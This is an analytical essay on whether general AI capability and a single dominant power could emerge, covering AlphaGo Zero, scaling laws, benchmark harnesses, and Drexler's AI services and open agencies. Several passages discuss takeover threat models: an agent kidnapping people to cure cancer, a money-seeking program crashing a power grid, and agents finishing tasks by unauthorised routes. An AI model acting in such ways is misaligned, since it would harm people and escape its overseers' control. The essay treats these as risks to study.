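| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

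The training runs were short but used a great deal of computing. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would take more than twelve years to play one after another, so roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once.

Design changes contributed to the improvement along with more computing. Silver and colleagues swapped parts between the old and new designs and measured the effect on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The search mattered more than either change. The larger version was rated 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest without looking ahead, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015.

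### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as support for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to matter a great deal. People had studied Go for centuries, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without any of that knowledge. An experiment by Silver and colleagues supports Yudkowsky's point. They trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted expert moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program still beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

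Yudkowsky also stressed that the program was simple: DeepMind had needed only one network and one fairly simple search. This contrasts with Hanson's view that adapting AI to a new field takes components from many specialised companies, which should stop any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress this fast.

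He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. But he argued that if Hanson was right that even general systems would improve slowly, one field at a time, with help from a whole market of suppliers, then a system without general intelligence should not have been able to do this.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer science already had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He thought DeepMind had added another good one but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. A team that found the last missing tool could get far ahead of everyone else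 only if a few simple tools were enough for almost every job, which he doubted.

Hanson was right that success in one closed game is weak evidence of general ability. But sorting is a poor comparison. Earlier Go programs were the kind of complicated combination he described, with features that experts had designed by hand, and DeepMind made its program stronger by removing that complexity. One reader of the exchange suggested that better evidence for Yudkowsky would be a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

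AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for a single winner than it first seemed. DeepMind published its method, and in 2018 researchers at Facebook released an open version, ELF OpenGo, that also beat professionals. Volunteers built another, Leela Zero, on donated computer time. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

### What the successors could and could not do

DeepMind soon applied a more general version of the algorithm, called AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and described the work in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Older chess programs were so closely tuned to chess that adapting one to another game took a great deal of work, whereas AlphaZero needed little more than the new rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played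 chess couldn't play Go. MuZero, a successor, didn't need to be given the rules because it learned to predict the results of its moves. It could also learn Atari video games, but it still needed a game that it could play an enormous number of times.

Silver and colleagues listed what someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game, including the exact rules, the scoring system, the input that matches the board's grid, and the assumption that a position is equivalent to its mirror image. They wrote that the approach suits contests in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. There, software can replay any situation without risk and can always determine who won. More computing power makes a better Go player, but it doesn't provide a simulator for medicine or government. A doctor can't treat the same patient five million times,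 and two ministers may never agree on whose budget was better.

### Why predicting words leads to other skills

A language model also trains on one narrow task. It reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then looks at the token that really came next and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. The model's average error is its loss:

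L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each correct token based on the tokens before it. Using natural logarithms, the loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half.

Predicting the next word has little use in itself, but the text to be predicted covers almost everything people write about. A model needs some geography to complete "the capital of Peru is" and arithmetic to complete "23 × 17 =". To predict the name after "the murderer was" in the last chapter of a detective story, it may need clues from the whole book. A small model can lower its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, but after that, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only knowledge or reasoning would fix. A language model therefore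 can't keep improving at this narrow task without acquiring broader skills, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training never rewarded knowledge of anything outside Go.

This explains how broad skills could arise, but a model might also do well with shallow patterns. Jakub Pachocki published evidence on this in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He described pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. He then reported the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training.

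GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 when predicting code and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, started solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to a choice between 2.1. These small changes in loss came with large changes in abilities other than predicting code.

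Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. So the loss curve may show that the next model will be a better predictor without showing what else it will be able to do.

### The scaling law of 2020 and its revision

Researchers can forecast the loss itself surprisingly well. The best-known early formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained many models of different sizes and found that, if data and training time were not in short supply, the loss followed

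L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Suppose N doubles from one billion to two billion. The new loss is the old one multiplied by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so it falls by about 5 per cent, from 2.38 to 2.25. Every further doubling takes off another 5 per cent. To halve the loss, a developer would need a model about 9,000 times as large.

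Returns like these look poor, and by themselves they suggest steadily diminishing gains, not an explosion. Developers still found them encouraging because the improvement was regular. A company could train a series of small models, extend the curve, and know roughly what loss a far more expensive model would reach before paying to train it.

The formula has since been replaced. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. The 2020 paper implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed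 DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of computing but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Their formula also has a floor. In the version of 2020, a large enough model could bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked, but nobody can predict every word that a person will write. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

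where D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the unpredictability of the text itself. Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is for OpenAI's data. He expects gains in loss to become smaller as models approach it, but he also expects each small gain to bring a larger gain in intelligence. So a flattening loss curve would not necessarily mean that capability was flattening too.

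### What reinforcement learning and tools added

Pretraining produces only part of a modern system, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure the rest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches a model skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. Developers also connect models to tools, so that a model can run a program or search the web instead of relying on what its network has stored.

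The second stage accounts for much of the recent progress. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was simply larger.

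Progress in pretraining then sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Mowshowitz mentions some doubts about the data, including a change between models in how text is divided into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from OpenAI's method of measurement. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The acceleration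 is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, though he adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

Reinforcement learning brings back some of the limits of AlphaGo Zero. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can each try to add a feature to the same piece of software, because engineers can copy the software too. But they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would notice and block them, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of work. Patel argues that this is why models learned to operate a computer more slowly than they learned to write code. The gap has since narrowed. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic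 reports a score of 89.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. That is the vendor's own figure, but it suggests that developers can make even awkward tasks grindable with enough effort.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure of overall capability, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from December 2024, at about 142. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Scores therefore rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1 and by about 17 points a year after that. Epoch changed its scoring method over this period, but it found that the change moved the stronger models by only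 about one point on average.

The index has no natural unit, so 17 points a year can't be converted into a number of jobs or discoveries. It also covers only abilities that someone has turned into a test with clear-cut scores. Epoch tried something closer to ordinary office work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier *Epoch Brief*, summarise the result as "not yet". They also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

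### Separating the model from its surroundings

A benchmark score measures a whole system, including the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test. The harness's effect is unusually clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game.

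In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each from a different harness. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

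| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score in the standard harness cost about $26,000, and its 99.9 per cent score cost about $19,000. TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, drew attention to the bottom row, where Astra with OpenAI's harness and no reasoning effort scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

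OpenAI had found the reason a few weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company explained that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

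Neither change told the model anything about the games. An accountant who had to throw away her working after every line would also do badly. A notebook would help her, but it would not teach accounting to her or anyone else. The choice of model still matters a great deal when the harness is the same. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official test and Astra 62.7 per cent. People who compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9 credited the newer model with an improvement that came partly from its harness, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did.

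Other results suggest that a harness can sometimes make an even bigger difference. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, against 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. In a separate trial by ARC Prize, Astra could also write and run code, and it built tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. In that trial a general model made narrow parts and used them together, which is almost the reverse of narrow parts adding up to a general system.

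ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is messier.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence no matter how much developers scale them. In September 2026 he still considered them "not a viable path", according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, an article in the French magazine Alliancy.

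One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model produces one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. By this argument, long reasoning should almost always fail.

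Current models reason at much greater length than that and get better results. The formula is correct, but its assumption is wrong, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. Mathematics gives the clearest evidence, since one bad step can ruin a proof. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In his newsletter *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check line by line. This claim needs more support than a newsletter, but the other evidence already weakens the argument from errors.

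LeCun also argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them plan. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability on a small scale, using games. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it invented, used them to plan several moves ahead, and needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. That is hard to describe as mere repetition of text. But the games take place on tiny grids, which OpenAI notes the model receives as text.

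The physical world is a harder test. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The work is useful, but it is among the most repetitive kinds of physical work, and the robot still failed about once in 25 attempts. A model that controls a robot must also learn from more than text, which is close to what LeCun recommends.

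His objection is strongest against systems that learn only by predicting text. Nobody has shown that such a system could reach human level, and developers have largely stopped testing this, since they now add images, practice on tasks, and tools. The objection has done badly as a forecast that systems built around language models would fail at long reasoning or unfamiliar puzzles.

### Where the breadth came from

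Language models became broader as they were scaled up. DeepMind also scaled up AlphaGo Zero, from 4.9 million games to 29 million, but got only a better Go player. Both systems had a narrow objective, which was to win at Go or to predict the next token. However, every position AlphaGo Zero saw came from one game, while the language models' text came from almost every subject that people write about. Scaling overcame the language models' narrow objective because their data were broad, but it has not overcome narrow data in either case.

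In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel goes further. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers keep widening and improving the data, not because the models have become much better at learning. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. LeCun has often pointed out that a child also takes in a vast amount through the eyes, which a word count leaves out. Patel adds that for each new skill, even polishing a Word document, developers pay hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes.

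If Patel is right, a language model's breadth comes partly from narrow lessons that developers have paid for one at a time, and Hanson was more right than his critics allowed when he expected general ability to take a huge amount of detail. But the detail went into the training data. The program has stayed fairly simple, as Yudkowsky expected, and one network holds all the lessons.

Patel's account doesn't explain everything, because nobody could have paid experts to write out the rules of ARC Prize's unpublished games or the solutions to open problems in mathematics. Models must be combining what they have learned in ways the experts did not spell out, most reliably where a computer can check the answer. This matters for an intelligence explosion because much of AI research is code and experiments with measurable results, which are easier to check than most human work. Decisions about which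 experiments should get a year of a company's computing power are harder to check, since each attempt is expensive and the results may take months.

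## Drexler's proposal: general capability from many specialised services

People can keep making the decisions that are hard to check while software does the work around them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, built an account of advanced AI on this idea and called it comprehensive AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that software could come to do everything a general system could do without anyone having to build one. Many specialised programs would share the work, and some would build new programs when a new kind of job came up.

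Drexler's proposal is a nearly pure version of the capability claim, since the parts are specialised, the whole is superintelligent, and nothing in it copies a human mind. He mostly disagrees with the claim about a single power. He thinks the services need not come under one authority, though he admits that one owner might get far ahead.

### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It typically delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. For example, a program that translates a contract is finished once it returns the translation.

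A service can have a bounded task and still have broad knowledge. A translator does better work if it understands psychology, history and chemistry, and Drexler thought translation systems might one day know far more about the world than any person. They would still count as narrow because they would use all that knowledge only to translate text.

The collection of services becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. Drexler takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to gain new abilities. People gain them by learning, and the collection can gain them by building new services. The collection could then cover any task that a single general mind could learn, even if each service could do only one kind of work.

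A large collection also needs a way to find the right member for each job. Drexler suggests that software could represent every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. It would then compare a request *q* with a service *k*:

similarity = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. A request to find tumours in a scan would land near the services that analyse X-rays and far from the ones that plan delivery routes. If no existing service was near enough, the request would go to a service that builds new ones.

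Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 that did something similar on a small scale. One component sent pieces of each sentence to a few out of thousands of small networks, which came to specialise without anyone assigning their specialities. But its developers trained the whole system together, so it is good evidence that a division of labour is useful and weaker evidence that the specialists have to be separate products.

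### Improvement without a self-improving program

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to come from a program that rewrites itself. Drexler thought such a program was an unnecessary complication. He reasoned that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. His conclusion follows from the premise, which he openly states as an assumption, but it is a large assumption.

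AI research includes inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do the others. A better chip-design service produces faster chips, which let the network-design service test more designs. One of those designs may then improve the next chip-design service. This feedback loop runs through several products, none of which has to change after its release. By 2017 researchers had already used learning programs to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

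The arrangement resembles Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, except that AI also does the toolmakers' work. This answers Yudkowsky's main objection to UberTool, that its tools would do too little of the thinking. Drexler saw "no obvious limits" to the pace of such a loop. But he did not estimate how quickly improvements become harder to find, so his argument has the same gap as Good's.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve today's problem. Software companies routinely separate the two by releasing a fixed version, collecting experience from many copies, and training a replacement centrally. In Drexler's example, N self-driving cars that pool their experience gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time, and each car bears only 1/N of the cost of training. A thousand cars collect in one day what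 a single car would need almost three years to collect. Drexler uses the example to show that no car has to modify itself, but it also shows why the company with the most cars has an advantage.

### Designing a drug

Drexler tests his idea on engineering design and on medical research. If the two discussions are put together, a search for a new antibiotic might go like this:

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
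|---|---|---|
| Aim | Question doctors and turn their answers into a specification | Which infection to treat and which side effects to accept |
| Design | Propose thousands of molecules, simulate them and discard the failures | Which of the surviving candidates to make |
| Criticism | Look for toxicity, high costs and errors in the simulations | Whether a flaw is bad enough to drop a candidate |
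| Laboratory work | Plan experiments, run equipment and analyse results | How much to spend and whether to test on people |
| Trials and use | Monitor patients and report unexpected harm | Whether to approve, prescribe or take the drug |

What the services learn from patients then goes into the next version of the design service.

People stay involved partly because they have conflicting goals. One candidate drug may cure more patients, while another may do less damage to the kidneys. Software can discard a drug that is worse than another in every respect, but it can't determine how much kidney damage is acceptable in exchange for more cures.

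Human choices offer little protection if the services can talk people into anything. Drexler's answer is that developers should score advice by *v*, the value of the outcome if the client follows it, and ignore *p*, the chance that the client does. A developer who rewards actual outcomes is in effect rewarding p × v. A drug worth 5 points that doctors accept 90% of the time then scores 4.5, and beats a better drug worth 8 points that they accept half the time, which scores 4. The adviser can also raise its score by becoming more persuasive. If the developer rewards *v* alone, the better drug wins and being more persuasive doesn't raise the score. Drexler warned that companies might still train their systems to maximise *p*, because popular advice is easier to sell.

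A single agent that did the whole job would work differently. Drexler quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer. Unless the instructions ruled it out, the system might steal resources, cover the living world with robotic laboratories, and kidnap people for experiments. The agent would pursue one goal at every stage, so anything that made a cure more likely would count as progress, and it would decide for itself when to stop. Kidnapping patients would not help the design service in the table, which receives a specification and returns a list of molecules.

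Drexler adds that efficient training removes whatever does not help with the task, so that well-optimised components have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is incomplete. Training removes behaviour that lowers the score, but a model rewarded for finishing a job gets the same reward if it finishes by an unauthorised route, which may be faster. A bounded task is safer than an unbounded one, but someone still has to check how the system carries it out.

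### Who would control the services

Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, from what Bostrom calls superpowers, which an agent has only if its capabilities exceed those of the rest of the world combined. A program that can outwit any human general gives its owner no superpower if every other army has such a program too. Drexler expected superhuman services to spread before anyone built a superhuman agent. Defenders could use these services to rehearse attacks, resolving every uncertainty in the imaginary attackers' favour, and then deploy far more resources than a real attacker would have.

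Drexler also thought people could set services against one another. One might propose a plan while others compete to find its flaws. If the critics have different training and no memory of earlier rounds, they have little opportunity to collude.

Drexler also saw no reason why leaders would hand over their biggest decisions. Machines have to control missile defences because people react too slowly, but governments work out nuclear strategy over years, even when the strategy calls for retaliation within minutes. A system that can make an excellent decision can also give a president several excellent options to choose from.

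These arguments are about whether AI would take power from people. They do much less to show that one group of people could not use AI to take power from the rest. The services could come from many suppliers or from just one, and Drexler concedes that accelerating research, driven by tools a company keeps to itself, could open a wide gap between competitors and concentrate strong capabilities in one leader.

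Drexler's plan for defence creates a further problem. It calls for surveillance good enough to put limits on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do, and the means to stop such actors. A single body with those powers would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Several governments might share them instead, but Drexler leaves open how they would come to trust the arrangement.

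Drexler acknowledges that a comprehensive collection of services could produce dangerous agents. It would include the service of building agents, so a customer could order one that modifies itself and pursues an open-ended goal. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. In his most concrete example, someone gives a learning program access to the Internet and rewards it for increasing the flow of money into certain bank accounts. The program might bet against a company's shares and then spread false news about it, or bring down a power grid.

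Comprehensive services would therefore make dangerous agents both less necessary and easier to build. Drexler's hope depends on defensive services working before someone reckless uses comprehensive services to build such an agent, and the technology doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Whether one large system would do better

Hanson's blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discusses the report and quotes at length from three critics. All three doubted that a collection of services could keep up with a single agent.

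Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once developers could build one. His evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to answer. It had replaced systems of hand-designed parts in computer vision and language, and it seemed to be doing the same in robotics. AlphaGo Zero also fits this pattern, since it became stronger when its designers merged two networks into one.

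Drexler had already addressed the case for end-to-end training in his report. He argued that it suits a task with one clear score, but that a general system would have many tasks with different scores. He found it implausible that training a single undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Separate components can also learn from a wider range of situations. A car trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so Drexler would give it a model of human behaviour learned in other settings.

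The playground example supports Shah's view at least as much. It shows that a driving system needs broad experience, and one network can learn from both roads and playgrounds if its developer has the data. Language models later learned from many kinds of text in the same way.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. In a novel, for example, the plot, characters and style depend on one another. Ngo also thought that if people had to understand what each part does and how the parts connect, the system would lose to competitors without that restriction. In his view, powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into a competitive system. He expected agents to eventually overtake collections of services, because agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work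 harder at improving themselves.

Drexler's main counterexample to the idea that general capability requires a single mind is the large organisation. Nobody could run a chemical company alone, and its chemists, accountants and engineers can train separately because most of what they need to know doesn't overlap. A single mind that did all their jobs would need the same divisions inside it, where outsiders could not see them. People also don't have to combine specialised AI services by hand, because coordination can be a service too.

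The coordinator is the weak point in this reply. Ngo argued that combining services for an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world. A manager has to be a generalist to take on any new project, work out which skills it needs and spot when two departments have misunderstood each other. If the coordinating service needs the same abilities, the collection contains a general system that uses the specialists as tools.

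Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic. He pointed out that Drexler had done something similar in nanotechnology, replacing the idea of tiny self-copying robots with something more like a factory. But McCluskey worried that if people have to check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure may come hours or months later than an agent would have delivered it. He had no realistic example in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though he found the cancer case close enough "to be unsettling".

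Drexler answers the objection well for medicine, where clinical trials take years and the law requires human oversight anyway, so a few more days of checking make little difference. He also thinks that basic AI research needs very little supervision, because a new algorithm does nothing in the world until someone applies it. The objection is stronger in areas such as financial trading, where an opponent can exploit every second of delay. Drexler himself expects people to give machines control there.

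### Hanson on making and buying

Hanson compared Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who expected one monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. Most scholars today don't expect this of unregulated firms, and economists have studied at length why some firms grow and others stay small. A firm's size depends largely on what it makes itself and what it buys. An airline plans its own timetable because the timetable affects almost everything else it does, but it buys fuel because a contract for fuel is easy to write. Firms grow when their activities need tight coordination or when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

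In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had asked how lumpy innovation is. In discussing Drexler's proposal, he asked how lumpy tasks are. A lumpy service does many tasks because splitting them up would cost too much, and a very large service of this kind would be frightening if it had the wrong values. Hanson thought the critics were overestimating how large these services would be, just as Marx had overestimated the size of firms. He accepted that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the software they replaced, but he expected systems of much wider scope to need far more structure.

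The outcome depends on how much groundwork the tasks share. Suppose, for illustration, that teaching a system language and common sense takes 100 units of training, and each speciality takes 2 more. Fifty services that each learn the groundwork separately would need 50 × 102 = 5,100 units, while a single system that learns it once would need 100 + 50 × 2 = 200. If the specialities had no groundwork in common, combining them would save nothing and might make the system harder to manage. Ngo had made the argument for sharing without numbers, writing that services with similar faculties would be more efficient as one.

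Language models have largely proved Ngo right. Translation, programming and legal work all depend on understanding language, and a developer has to pay to build that understanding only once. This result fits Hanson's economic argument that a large shared cost produces a large unit, though it fits his expectations less well.

Hanson thinks anyone who fears large AI firms should remove the policies that favour size, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on trade between firms that don't apply to transfers within a firm. Those reforms might help small companies that add a speciality to someone else's model, but they would not make the model itself cheaper to train.

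### Drexler's reassessment and open agencies

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler revisited the report. He thought its abstract picture of AI development still fitted the facts well, but admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

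In 2019 Drexler had argued that combining broad abilities in one system would only add complexity. He later wrote that language models had weakened that argument considerably, but not fatally. He also thought general agents were easier to build than he had believed, and likely to appear even if they offered little that specialised services could not. Models trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of character, and he was not reassured by how readily they might act out a dangerous one.

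Drexler kept the idea of bounded roles. A company can give a general model instructions and some extra training, then use it as a specialist. Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. This preserves his account of services but changes what it implies about capability. General capability came from combining narrow systems in the 2019 version, whereas the most important systems in the 2023 version are broad before anyone assigns them a job. Their success is therefore no evidence that narrow systems would have been enough.

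Drexler called the new arrangement an open agency, using "agency" as in "space agency". Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and further models carry it out within a budget and a deadline. Outsiders can inspect the plans and the roles, which they can't do when one agent does everything inside a single network. Patchwork AGI is a later, related idea in which nobody needs to have designed the network of systems.

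An open agency could run inexpensively on copies of one model with different instructions, but a critic with the same training as the proposer may overlook the proposer's mistakes. Drexler therefore wanted the models to differ in training and knowledge as well as instructions.

### Services and agents in 2026

Drexler was right about how AI would improve. Developers release fixed versions of a model and train successors centrally, while AI does more and more of the research. Anthropic's figure for its own automated research measures this kind of progress, which hasn't required a program that rewrites its own code. Drexler was also right that useful services would come before capable agents. Customers were paying for machine translation and chatbots well before a model could work alone for hours.

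Drexler was mostly wrong that the parts would be specialised. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge, but companies now sell models that cover much of it. Shah's forecast was better on this point. Still, the software around a model matters more than a strict believer in end-to-end training would expect. A different harness sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, though it mostly preserved the model's own reasoning and added no specialised systems.

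Drexler's claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up worst. Developers sell the same models both as services that answer questions and as agents that operate a computer, and customers have reason to want the agents because they need less supervision. One reader of the 2023 reassessment also suggested that an owner who only wants to get richer would pay a great deal for an agent that earns money by any means it can find, whether or not its work is useful to anyone else.

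Drexler could reply that most of today's agents are still services because they work on a job that ends. A model that repairs a piece of software and then stops does fit his definition. But often only the user's instructions limit the job. The same user can next ask the same model to keep making money indefinitely, leaving only the developer's training and safeguards to prevent it. In 2019 Drexler imagined that a customer would have to order a dangerous agent specially, but a customer with a general model may already have most of one.

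## Groups of AI agents that act as one system

A network of AI agents could become general before any single agent does, without anyone planning it. Companies already run large numbers of agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. This may happen if these agents can find one another and pass work along. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), and they cite Drexler's services as a forerunner.

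If the hypothesis is right, general capability could come from limited parts, as the capability claim requires. Whether the hypothesis also supports the claim about a single power is less clear, because a network with thousands of members could be thousands of actors or one.

### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four AI agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D can run code, so it looks for trends in those figures. Agent A combines the results into a summary. The group can analyse a company's finances, though none of the four agents could do it alone.

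The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A leading language model could probably write the whole report if its owner gave it a search engine and a way to run code. Agent D is therefore limited by its tools rather than by a lack of general ability, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a deeper kind of specialisation, in which developers build knowledge of one field into the software around a model. This can make the agent worse at everything else.

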